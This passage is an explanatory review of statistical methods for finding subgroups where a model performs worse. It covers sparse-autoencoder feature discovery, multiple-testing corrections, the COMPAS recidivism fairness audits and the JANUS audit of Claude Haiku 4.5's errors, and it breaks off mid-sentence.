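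One application used a survey experiment on inflation. Some participants read an expert explanation that blamed rising prices on pent-up demand after the pandemic, and the next day they explained the inflation in their own words. Carlson tested 5,420 features on 758 answers. The number that differed significantly between those who had read the explanation and the others depended on the correction.

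| Correction, at the 5% level | Features found |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 97 |
| Familywise error rate, using correlations | 106 |
| k-FWER, with *k* = 5 | 162 |

The original researchers had coded the answers by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. Carlson's method found a similar increase for a feature described as representing words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending". It also found increases the hand coding had missed, such as in words about greed. Many of the 162 features overlap in meaning, so they represent far fewer than 162 separate findings.

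The same guarantee is more useful for a long list than for a short one. With 162 findings, we can be fairly confident that at least 158 are real. In a second experiment, where participants read news articles about inflation, three features passed the stricter familywise correction and 17 passed 5-FWER. Up to four of those 17, or nearly a quarter, could be false without breaking the guarantee.

An auditor may prefer to directly limit the share of findings that are false. Carlson shows how to do this by adding the next-strongest candidates and assuming that all of them are false. Adding 13 candidates to the 162 would give 175 findings with at most 17 false ones, again with 95% confidence, which keeps the false share below 10%.

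These guarantees are for large samples, but the experiments had only hundreds of answers. Carlson ran placebo tests in a third experiment, which had 879 answers, and the error control appeared reliable.

### Describing a feature in words

SAE features don't come with names, so Carlson gives a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and asks what they have in common. A second language model judges whether the resulting description fits each held-out text. The *detection score* is the share of held-out texts for which this judgment matches whether the feature is active. Carlson calls a feature well interpreted if its score is above 0.75.

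This score can be misleading for rare features. If a feature is active on 5% of texts, a description that fits no texts at all would score 0.95. Precision and recall would reveal the problem. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. Carlson defines both measures but uses accuracy in the applications.

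A description based on the strongest activations may also be too narrow for the subgroup. In the news classifier, Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature that activated most strongly on mentions of nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general. If the subgroup includes every article that activates the feature at all, "nuclear weapons" describes only part of it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by testing the description itself. Its method, HypotheSAEs, has four steps.

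1. **Train an SAE.** It splits the embeddings of the texts into features.
2. **Select features.** A regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients picks a fixed number of features, here 20, that together predict the outcome.
3. **Describe them.** GPT-4o compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and proposes several descriptions. The method keeps the one that best separates the two sets.
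4. **Test the descriptions.** GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each description. A regression then tests whether each description predicts the outcome given the other 19, with a Bonferroni correction.

Movva and colleagues tested this on headlines with their click rates, restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and US congressional speeches with the speaker's party. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 were significant on held-out texts, compared with at most 24 for any of the three earlier methods. For instance, headlines that mentioned surprise got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question got fewer.

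They also prove how much a gap can change when we replace a feature with its description. Let S(Z) be the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that do not, and S(Ẑ) the same difference for the description, ignoring the sign in both cases. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the description)

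If the outcome is whether the model made an error, S is the size of the performance gap. Suppose a feature has a gap of 20 points, its description has 90% precision and 90% recall, and 95% of texts lack the feature. Then δ is about 0.105, so the gap for the description must be at least 9.5 points. If precision and recall are 80%, δ is about 0.21 and the description might have no gap at all. A detection score just above 0.75 therefore gives little assurance that a feature's gap also applies to the texts its description fits.

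The table compares one application of each method.

| | Enkhbayar | Carlson | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome or comparison | Positive or negative sentence | Whether participants read an explanation | Which headline got more clicks |
| Candidates tested | 512 features | 5,420 features | 20 descriptions |
| Error control | FDR, 10% target | 5-FWER, 5% level | Bonferroni, 5% level |
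| Findings | 129 | 162 | 15 |
| Held-out check | None | Whether descriptions match features | Whether descriptions predict the outcome |

Carlson argues against selecting features by how well they predict an outcome, because this narrows the search and gives researchers another choice that could influence the results. Carlson's method also works with a few hundred texts because it uses a pretrained SAE, whereas Movva and colleagues trained their own on 8,800 to 200,000 examples. But an audit report will usually describe an affected subgroup in words, and only HypotheSAEs tests whether such descriptions predict the outcome in new texts.

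### What to test against without group labels

All three methods need an outcome or comparison for each text. The SAE can supply candidate subgroups without labels, but it can't show whether a model performs worse on any of them. Enkhbayar's experiment was easier in this respect than most audits, because someone had already labelled every sentence.

If the auditor has the correct answers, the outcome can be whether the model made an error instead of a group label. The features then take the place of the missing group labels. This is the most useful option because it measures performance directly. HypotheSAEs and Carlson's method can both use an SAE separate from the model under audit, so they also work when the auditor can't see inside that model.

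Without correct answers, the auditor can use existing records, such as whether the chatbot refused a request or the user complained. The auditor can also compare responses to matched prompts, or responses from different models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared models and found that Grok-4 asked users for more context far more often than GPT-5 did. This comparison needs no human labels because the auditor knows which model wrote each response. But it shows only that the responses differ, and someone still has to judge which are better.

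*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. An auditor who already has a subgroup in mind may do better to identify its members directly, for example by using a language detector to find reviews in Spanish.

### Features that predict behaviour may not change it

A feature can predict a model's errors without causing them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose two internal values are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first value gives a slope of 1, but changing the first value alone has no effect. The observed data would be the same if the output depended only on the first value, so no statistic from those data could tell the two cases apart.

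To predict the effect of a change, we need to know how the model responds to it. Guo and colleagues use the formula

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activations, and Δ(H) is the change we make to them, such as switching off a feature. F is the output, and the *gradient* ∇F(H) is how fast the output rises as each activation increases. To predict the effect of the change, we multiply the change in each activation by the gradient for that activation, add up the results, and average over prompts (the E in the formula). For example, if a change lowers one activation by 2, and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of that activation, the predicted effect is −0.2.

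Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or language. They used a statistical method to select features associated with the model's output, then switched them off one at a time and measured the change in the probability of the answer. They compared each change with two predictions. One came from the gradient and the other from a *probe*, which here is a regression of the output on the feature's activation at the last token of the prompt.

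| Model | Gradient predicts the right direction | Probe predicts the right direction | Probe predicts almost no change, gradient predicts one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probe's figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the study counts a prediction of no change as wrong. The last column shows how often the probe missed an effect that the gradient predicted. In most of these cases, the feature was never active at the last token, which is the only one the probe reads. The Llama results are less certain because they cover fewer than 30 feature-task pairs.

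The probes also overstated the size of the effects. For small changes along a feature's direction, the gradient typically predicted an effect only 3% to 5% as large as the probe implied, and measured effects closely matched the gradient's predictions. But gradients become unreliable for large changes. When the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, most gradient predictions were off by more than half their size.

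Ranking features by association can mislead in the same way. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

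A performance gap can be real even if the feature doesn't cause the errors. If a model makes errors on 25% of new articles with a certain feature and on 10% of other articles, people who rely on the model for articles with that feature get worse results, even if suppressing the feature would change nothing. But the gap alone doesn't show that suppressing the feature would reduce the errors, so a developer has to test this by suppressing it and measuring the error rate again.

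## Recidivism scores: testing many overlapping groups at once

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores with records of who reoffended within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk score. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) used ProPublica's records for 6,781 people to look for differences between much narrower groups.

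Race, sex and age are recorded here, so the auditor doesn't need clusters or proxies, but nobody knows in advance which combinations matter. The statistics work for subgroups defined by any recorded columns, so an auditor without demographic data could group X-rays by hospital or reviews by language.

### How combinations hide a gap

Suppose race and sex each divide the people who did not reoffend into equal halves, and the tool has these false positive rates:

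| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| White | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Both races | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An auditor who compares the sexes and then the races finds a rate of 30% in every group, even though the rate for Black men is five times the rate for Black women. This is a milder version of the example by Kearns and colleagues, in which only Black men and white women got positive decisions.

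Checking every combination of values across three columns is easy, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of columns. A subgroup can fix each column at one of its values or leave it open, so 15 columns with five values each give 6^15 combinations, or about 470 billion.

Kearns and colleagues prove that no fast method can always find the subgroups with gaps. Their proof links the search to the problem of predicting a model's decisions from people's attributes. Suppose half of all decisions are positive, and a subgroup with a share *s* of the population gets positive decisions at a rate *g* above the average. If we guess "positive" for its members and "negative" for everyone else, we will be right with probability

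½ + 2sg

In the example, half of all decisions are positive, and Black men, who are a quarter of the population, always get a positive one. A rule that predicts a positive decision for Black men and a negative one for everyone else is therefore right 75% of the time. A fast method that always found such subgroups would also always find prediction rules that beat guessing. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always find such rules for combinations of yes/no attributes. This limit applies to the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data.

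Kearns and colleagues also weight each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. A 20-point gap in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population counts as much as a 2-point gap in one that makes up half. This keeps the audit from flagging gaps in groups too small to measure, but it also means a model can pass while seriously harming a small minority.

### Two searches through recorded columns

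Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, which looks for large subgroups with few defining conditions and a high average loss. The loss must be significantly higher than everyone else's under Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. The *effect size* must also reach a threshold:

φ = √2 · (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

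An effect size of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart.

The tool can search in two ways. One is a *decision tree*, which splits the data by one column at a time to separate errors from correct predictions. Its branches are the candidate subgroups. Because the branches divide people into groups that don't overlap, the tree can miss one of two overlapping subgroups. It could also miss a pattern like the one in the table, where neither race nor sex separates the errors on its own.

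The *lattice search* tests each condition on its own, then adds a second condition to those that did not pass, then a third. It could find both affected groups in the table. But it doesn't search within a subgroup it has already reported, so a finding about women could hide that the gap comes only from women under 25. When the researchers planted subgroups by randomly flipping labels, the lattice search recovered them more accurately than the tree, and k-means clustering did much worse than either.

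Slice Finder limits false findings with *alpha-investing*. Each test uses up part of an error budget, and each significant result adds some back. Unlike the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, this doesn't require the auditor to know the number of tests beforehand. It limits the *marginal* false discovery rate, the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings. This can be far below the ordinary false discovery rate, which is the average share of an audit's findings that are false. If half of all audits report one false finding and the other half report 99 true ones, the marginal rate is 1% (0.5 / 50), but the ordinary rate is 50%.

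The guarantee also assumes that nobody has already filtered the candidates by their results. Slice Finder tests only candidates that have a large effect size in the same data. For a subgroup of 25 people compared with thousands of others whose losses have the same variance, an effect size of 0.4, the threshold in several of the experiments, corresponds to a t-statistic of 2 and a p-value of about 0.03. So every subgroup of this size that passes the filter will also pass a test at the 0.05 level. Among 1,000 such subgroups with no true gap, nearly 30 would pass both by chance.

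Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replace the tests with a score:

score = α(ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

Here ē_S is the average error in the subgroup, ē is the average error overall, |S| is the subgroup's size and *n* is the size of the dataset. The first term raises the score of subgroups with high error, the second lowers the score of small subgroups, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.95, a subgroup with 10% of the data and twice the average error scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5. A subgroup with 1% of the data needs more than six times the average error to score above zero.

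The published algorithm lists α as 0.5, but at that value no subgroup can score above zero. The score is then half of *n*/|S| times (the subgroup's share of all errors − 1), and that share can't exceed 1. SliceLine returns only subgroups with positive scores, so an auditor has to choose a higher α.

SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest scores among all subgroups above a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger. It can skip many combinations of conditions because adding a condition never increases a subgroup's size or total error, which limits how high the narrower subgroups can score.

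SliceLine's ranking is exact only for the data it was run on, and SliceLine has no test for statistical significance. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false findings unlikely because the list is short, the minimum subgroup size is usually large and people inspect the results. But chance can put subgroups near the top of the list, as it can with features in SAEfarer's ranking.

### Flagging a harmed subgroup and certifying an adequate one

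Cherian and Candès provide the missing statistics. They define the gap for a subgroup G as

ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ

L measures performance for each person, E[L | G] is its average in the subgroup, and θ is a target, such as the average for everyone. To audit false positive rates, they include only people who did not reoffend, set L to 1 for those labeled high-risk and 0 for the rest, and use the overall false positive rate as θ.

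An auditor *flags* a subgroup by reporting that its gap exceeds a tolerance, and *certifies* it as adequate by reporting that its gap is within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points. If the data show that a subgroup's gap is between 8 and 14 points, the auditor can flag it. If the gap is between −3 and 4 points, the auditor can certify it. If a small subgroup's gap could be anywhere between −4 and 12 points, the auditor can do neither, so the absence of a flag does not mean that the model is adequate.

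A false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, but a false certificate can leave people exposed to a harmful model. Cherian and Candès therefore limit the false discovery rate among flags and the probability of issuing even one false certificate.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup

Certification requires bounds that hold for all the gaps at once. Cherian and Candès compute them with the *bootstrap*. The auditor draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and records how much each subgroup's gap changes. Doing this many times shows how much the gaps vary by chance.

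In the simplest version, the auditor records only the largest movement in each round and uses the value that 5% of rounds exceed as the margin of error for every subgroup. This accounts for overlap because each new dataset moves the results for overlapping subgroups together.

This version fails when some subgroups are small. The error rate of a subgroup with two people can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it will often move the most. That movement then sets a huge margin even for subgroups with thousands of members. With many tiny subgroups, the bootstrap also can't estimate the margin reliably.

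To fix this, Cherian and Candès first multiply each movement by roughly the square of the subgroup's share of the data, *p*. If *t* is the resulting cutoff, the lower bound is

lower bound = observed gap − t / p²

This is valid in large samples, but the margin grows too quickly as subgroups shrink. The margin for a subgroup with 10% of the data is 25 times as large as for one with half the data, while chance variation is only about 2.2 times as large. A second rescaling makes the margin proportional to 1/√p for subgroups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the data.

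In a simulation with 400 observations, the rescaled bounds certified 43% of the subgroups whose error was truly below a limit, compared with 15% for the first fix. With 1,600 observations, the figures were 74% and 38%. The bounds were somewhat too optimistic in small samples. With 100 to 400 observations, they all held at once in 81% to 86% of trials, below the 90% target.

### What the COMPAS audit found

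To audit false positive rates, Cherian and Candès counted scores of 5 or more as high risk. They tested 58 combinations of race, sex and age (one passage in their paper gives 48) for rates more than 5 percentage points above average. For each subgroup, they used the bootstrap to estimate the standard error of the gap between its rate and the average. A gap of 15 points with a standard error of 4, for example, is 2.5 standard errors above the 5-point tolerance, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the subgroups' p-values with a false discovery rate of 10%.

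Among Black defendants, the audit mainly flagged younger people. It also flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, so the problem affects young defendants more generally, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

A high-risk label can be equally reliable in two groups that have different false positive rates. Northpointe, the company that created COMPAS, argued for judging the tool by its *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of people with a high-risk label who go on to reoffend. Suppose that in each group the tool labels 60% of reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of people with the label reoffend. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend, their false positive rates are 40% and 17%, respectively.

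Cherian and Candès certified, with 90% confidence, that the PPV was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This supports Northpointe's claim that the label is no less reliable for Black defendants, but not that it is equally reliable for everyone. They also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as having a PPV at least 5 points below average. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three results overlap, and the gap for women could come mostly from those under 25.

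The proof that the flags' false discovery rate is at most 10% covers groups that do not overlap, and overlapping groups when the measure is yes/no, such as a high-risk label. The proof assumes a known target, but the audit's target was an average estimated from the same data. Cherian and Candès therefore ran simulations on census data, including some with an estimated target. The false discovery rate stayed well below 10% with samples of 100 to 3,200 people.

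The audit could still miss large gaps in small subgroups. If the overall false positive rate is 30%, a subgroup with 100 people who did not reoffend needs an observed rate of about 47% to get a p-value of 0.01 against the 5-point tolerance.

### Searching one half of the data and testing the other

An auditor may want to consider an unlimited family of subgroups, such as every possible age range combined with every other column. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data in half for this. The auditor can fit a regression tree on the first half to predict each person's loss from the recorded columns, and use the tree's final branches as the subgroups. The auditor then calculates a p-value for each subgroup on the second half and applies Benjamini-Hochberg. The branches do not overlap, which is one of the two cases the proof covers. A holdout set works here, unlike in the cell studies, because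 the tree assigns new people to subgroups without using the model's errors on them.

Slice Finder's lattice search or SliceLine could replace the tree in the first stage. The second half of the data would filter out their chance findings, but the proof would require a yes/no measure because the subgroups could overlap. For a list fixed in advance, such as the COMPAS combinations, splitting the data would only reduce statistical power.

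### Replacing the bootstrap with reweighting

*Empirical likelihood* measures uncertainty without repeated resampling. The auditor reweights the data just enough to make a gap match a hypothetical value, then measures how far the weights are from equal.

Suppose a model makes 30 errors on 100 people, and we want to test whether its true error rate is 20%. Each person starts with a weight of 1/100. To bring the weighted error rate down to 20%, we give each error a weight of 0.2/30 and each correct prediction a weight of 0.8/70. The test statistic is

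−2 Σ log(100 · wᵢ) = 5.6

where wᵢ is the new weight of person *i*. If the true rate is 20%, this statistic approximately follows a standard distribution, the chi-square with one degree of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.018.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, from January 2026, extends this to several groups at once. In simulations with two to ten groups and 2,000 to 8,000 observations, its 95% confidence regions contained the true gaps 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 observations, the simulation took 50 minutes with the bootstrap and 28 minutes with empirical likelihood. A variant that uses a direct formula for the weights took about two seconds, and its regions contained the true gaps 91% to 95% of the time.

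This comparison used only the bootstrap's first fix, without the second rescaling, and the simulated groups did not overlap. Overlapping groups can violate the joint test's requirement that no group's result follow from the others. If the list contains Black men, Black women and all Black defendants, the third result follows from the first two whenever there are no gaps. An auditor therefore could not test every COMPAS combination jointly and would have to drop some. The paper proves control of false flags only for groups that do not overlap.

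The January paper also certifies a model as fair whenever its test finds no significant gap. This is much weaker than certification by Cherian and Candès, who require evidence that the gap is small. With few enough people in the data, even a very unfair model would usually get the weaker certificate.

### Choosing between false flags and missed gaps

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (October 2026), Tang, Xie and Zhu extend the approach to gaps above a chosen tolerance. Their "violation certification" corresponds to flagging, since it means formally reporting that a gap exceeds the tolerance. The test has a false-positive rate of 5% when the gap equals the tolerance, and a lower rate when the gap is smaller. They also propose two screening tests for when missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm.

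They simulated 26 separate groups with 1,000 observations in total and applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% to each test. In the table's second column, every group's gap equals the tolerance of 0.25. In the last two columns, every gap exceeds it by the amount given.

| Test | Audits with a false flag, normal data | Violations found, normal data, 0.25 above | Violations found, skewed data, 0.10 above |
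|---|---|---|---|
| Formal test | 5% | 29% | 60% |
| Ordinary t-test | 3% | 25% | 28% |
| Screening test | 27% | 32% | 56% |
| Stronger screening test | 90% | 59% | 69% |

The formal test clearly improves on the t-test for skewed data, but neither 2026 paper simulated yes/no outcomes, so how much it helps with error rates is unknown.

The screening tests are harder to justify. They pair up the members of a subgroup and use both the sums and the differences within pairs. They count the sums, which reflect the gap, only if they exceed the tolerance by enough. They always count the differences, but any gap cancels out of these, so they add only noise. As a result, even a subgroup with no gap triggers an alert about 5% of the time before any correction for multiple tests.

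For a gap exactly at the tolerance, the stronger screening test has a false-alert rate of 12.6% in large samples (5% + 95% × 8%). The paper's formulas imply that running the formal test at a 12.6% level would detect more violations and raise fewer false alerts than the screening test. Tang and colleagues do not claim that Benjamini-Hochberg controls false flags for the screening tests.

They also applied the formal test to COMPAS and found, with 90% confidence, that the PPV was at least 2.51 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They call this a stronger result than the bootstrap's 1.87 points, but the two analyses used different selections of records, reported as 2,174 and 2,525 people.

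The new bound also appears too high. For the same comparison, the January paper gives a 90% interval of 2.2 to 5.5 points, which is 3.3 points wide. Even if the 2,174 people were split evenly between two groups with PPVs near 60%, the interval should be about 7 points wide. The method assumes that error in the comparison value is negligible, but the PPV for white defendants is also an estimate from a limited sample. Allowing for that uncertainty would lower the October bound to roughly 1 point, which casts doubt on the conclusion that the gap exceeds a 1-point tolerance.

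Tang and colleagues report a much larger gap for white women under 25, whose PPV was at least 15.4 points below average at the 90% level. They did not correct this result for the number of subgroups tested. The bootstrap audit did make such a correction and had flagged the same group. However, both analyses used ProPublica's data, so confirming the gap would require records of other defendants.

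## A language model's errors: decoys, holdout checks and missed differences

An auditor can search a language model's errors in a similar way, using properties of the questions instead of a defendant's race, sex and age. Repantis and colleagues did this for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. It is now well behind the strongest models (Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page ranks it 109th of 240), so the audit method matters more here than the particular errors. The method, JANUS, looks for patterns in one part of the data and checks them in another. The researchers also measured how often it finds patterns that don't exist and how often it misses real ones.

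### How decoys set a threshold

JANUS starts with a fixed list of *descriptors*, which are yes/no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is longer than the median. A descriptor's gap is the model's error rate on questions with the property minus its error rate on the other questions, so a negative gap means a lower error rate on questions with the property.

JANUS creates *decoys* to see how large a gap chance can produce. It picks a descriptor at random and shuffles its yes/no values across the discovery set. If 30 of 80 questions had the property, 30 random questions now have it, while the model's errors stay on the same questions. Any gap for the shuffled descriptor is therefore due to chance.

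Decoys have a longer history in mass spectrometry, where researchers identify peptides (short chains of amino acids) by matching measurements to a database. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (2019) describes how researchers shuffle or reverse each peptide in the database to make false ones, then use the number of matches to these to estimate how many of the other matches are wrong. Knockoffs are another kind of decoy. Unlike JANUS's separate shuffles, they preserve the correlations between candidates.

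Suppose there are *L* descriptors and *K* decoys. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of descriptors with a gap of at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys that meet the same condition. JANUS estimates the *false discovery proportion* (FDP), the share of selected descriptors that are false findings, as

estimated FDP(τ) = (L / K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

D(τ)/K is the share of decoys that pass. Multiplying it by *L* gives the number of descriptors we would expect to pass by chance, and dividing that by R(τ), the number that did pass, gives the estimated share of false findings. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. In the first audit, which had 10 descriptors and 200 decoys, six descriptors passed at a threshold of about 25 points. Each passing decoy adds 10/200, or 0.05, to the expected number of false findings, so at most 12 decoys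 can have reached the threshold (12 × 0.05 / 6 = 10%).

JANUS then checks the selected descriptors on the holdout set. It *confirms* a descriptor if its gap there has the same sign as before and is at least 10 points, and if both groups contain enough questions. This is not a significance test. In a holdout set of 75 questions, an irrelevant property that half of them share will pass about one time in five.

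### Following a code through linked tables

The first audit tested whether JANUS could find a difficulty the researchers had built in. Each of 160 questions asked Claude for a renewal code in a document made up of tables. In the easy version, one table linked each project directly to its code. In the hard version, Claude had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. In one typical error, it stopped after the first lookup and answered with the vendor.

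The questions and their documents also varied in four other ways. Some questions named a staff badge instead of a project. Some documents had rows with the same or similar names, some had the needed rows near the ends of the tables, and some had each table written as running text. The list of descriptors contained all five properties and five combinations of them.

Claude answered 102 questions correctly. It got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six descriptors.

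| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap in discovery set | Gap in holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, staff badge | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, staff badge, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
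| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five all involve a long chain, so they are not separate causes of error. The published rates imply that Claude got 25 of the 40 long-chain questions with similar names wrong, and 27 of the 40 without them, so similar names didn't make long chains harder. The combination of long chains and similar names has a 35-point gap across the full data only because its comparison group includes all the short-chain questions.

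The list of confirmed patterns includes "long chain, running text", but Claude made 23 errors on the 40 long-chain questions with running text and 29 on the 40 with ordinary tables. A developer misled by the list into converting running text to ordinary tables could make performance worse.

The position of the needed rows is a separate pattern. With a long chain, Claude got about 43% of questions wrong when those rows were near the end, and about 88% when they were not. Repantis and colleagues treat this position effect as specific to their experiment. The six confirmed descriptors thus reflect two main patterns.

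The researchers also repeated the analysis with 200 other random splits of the same answers. JANUS confirmed the long-chain descriptor in all 200, but confirmed the combination of a long chain and running text in only 138. With a different split, the researchers might have reported a shorter list.

Standard tests gave similar results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 10% selected the same six descriptors, while an uncorrected test at the 5% level selected four. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can select more descriptors than the uncorrected test because its limit for the sixth-smallest of ten p-values is 0.06. All the selected descriptors passed the holdout check. Decoys had no advantage here because an auditor can calculate exact p-values for yes/no properties.

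### Two benchmarks with nothing confirmed

The other two audits used public benchmarks, where nobody knows the true patterns. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Claude answered 84 of 150 correctly, and the seven descriptors included the number of reasoning steps and the distance between the relevant paragraphs. LongBench v2 questions are about long documents. The researchers used the 115 of its 503 questions that met their limits on length and format, and tested 41 descriptors, such as question type and subject area. Claude answered 56 of the 115 correctly.

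No descriptor passed the discovery stage on either benchmark. But when the researchers ran SliceLine, which ranks combinations of conditions by error rate and size, it returned subgroups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85% to 93% on LongBench, compared with 51% overall.

These results are consistent because JANUS never tested SliceLine's combinations. The LongBench subgroup with a 93% error rate had three conditions: shorter documents, questions that shared many words with the document, and few names or similar phrases. One MuSiQue subgroup used a property that JANUS had excluded because 141 of the 150 questions had it.

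Chance could explain the 93% if the subgroup is small, but the study does not give its size. Suppose a model gets half of all questions wrong at random, and an auditor tries every combination of three conditions from 41 yes/no properties, which makes about 85,000 subgroups. If each subgroup contained 14 questions, about 80 subgroups would have at least 13 errors by chance. If each contained 32, SliceLine's default minimum, a subgroup with 30 or more errors would turn up in only about one audit in 100. To judge such a finding, a reader needs the size of the subgroup and preferably its error rate on new questions.

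In a separate analysis of 34 LongBench descriptors, 20 had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. Claude's error rate in the discovery set was 36 points lower on questions with many names and similar phrases, but the difference shrank to 5 points in the holdout set. The p-value in the discovery set was 0.008 before the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 34 tests and 0.28 after it.

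Without the decoys, three of the 20 descriptors would have passed the holdout check. That is no more than we would expect by chance, because an irrelevant property passes a holdout check of this size about a fifth of the time. The 10-point rule therefore needs a strict discovery stage before it.

### How often JANUS reports a false pattern

The researchers measured false reports by shuffling Claude's errors within the discovery and holdout sets, which broke any link between errors and descriptors. They did this 50,000 times for each audit and counted how often each method selected at least one descriptor.

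| Audit | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini-Hochberg, discovery | Benjamini-Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench because it compared 41 descriptors with only 100 decoys. If no descriptor is linked to the errors, all 141 gaps are due to chance, and the largest one belongs to a descriptor about 29% of the time (41/141). When it does, no decoy reaches that gap, so the estimated FDP is zero and the descriptor passes. The measured rate was somewhat lower, probably because the real descriptors overlap and some gaps are tied.

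Using more decoys makes JANUS less likely to select a false pattern. With 1,000 decoys, it selected one in 9.8% of LongBench runs before the holdout check and 3.7% after it. Extra decoys add little work because they reuse the same model answers, so an auditor has little reason to stop at 100.

The knockoff method described earlier guards against this problem by adding 1 to its count of chance findings, which JANUS does not do. Rajchert and Keich (2022) proved in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition* that for common targets such as 5% and 10%, adding less than 1 cannot increase the number of findings while always keeping the guarantee.

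Adding 1 would have made the LongBench audit much stricter. Even if no decoys passed, the expected number of false findings would be 0.41, so at least five descriptors would have to pass to bring the estimated share of false findings below 10%. With 100 decoys, the audit could then never have found an isolated pattern. Adding 1 would also not automatically extend the guarantee to JANUS, because the guarantee is for methods that pair each candidate with its own decoy, while JANUS compares all the descriptors with one shared pool.

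### How large a difference JANUS can detect

The researchers also simulated audits with one real pattern. Half the questions had a certain property, and the model made errors on 40% of the questions without it and a higher percentage of those with it. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the pattern in 10,000 simulations.

| Audit size | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 15-point gap | Gap needed for 80% power |
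|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables (160 questions) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue (150 questions) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115 questions) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

JANUS found the long-chain pattern because the gap was nearly 60 points. In simulated audits of LongBench's size, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point gap 3.8% of the time. When no patterns existed, it confirmed a false one in 8.5% of simulations, more than twice as often. A single confirmed pattern from an audit of that size would therefore also be weak evidence.

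More data would not fully solve the problem, because JANUS requires a 10-point gap in the holdout set. If the true gap is exactly 10 points, the measured gap will fall below 10 about half the time, however large the set is. If the true gap is 5 points, a larger holdout set makes confirmation less likely, since the measured gap will be closer to 5. By the researchers' approximation, a true gap of 15 points needs about 280 holdout questions for an 80% chance of passing this stage, and a gap of 12 points needs about 1,700. An auditor who wants to detect 10-point gaps should therefore set the minimum well below 10 or use a significance test on the holdout set.

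### How many examples an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of examples needed to compare two groups. For a test of whether any gap exists, it is

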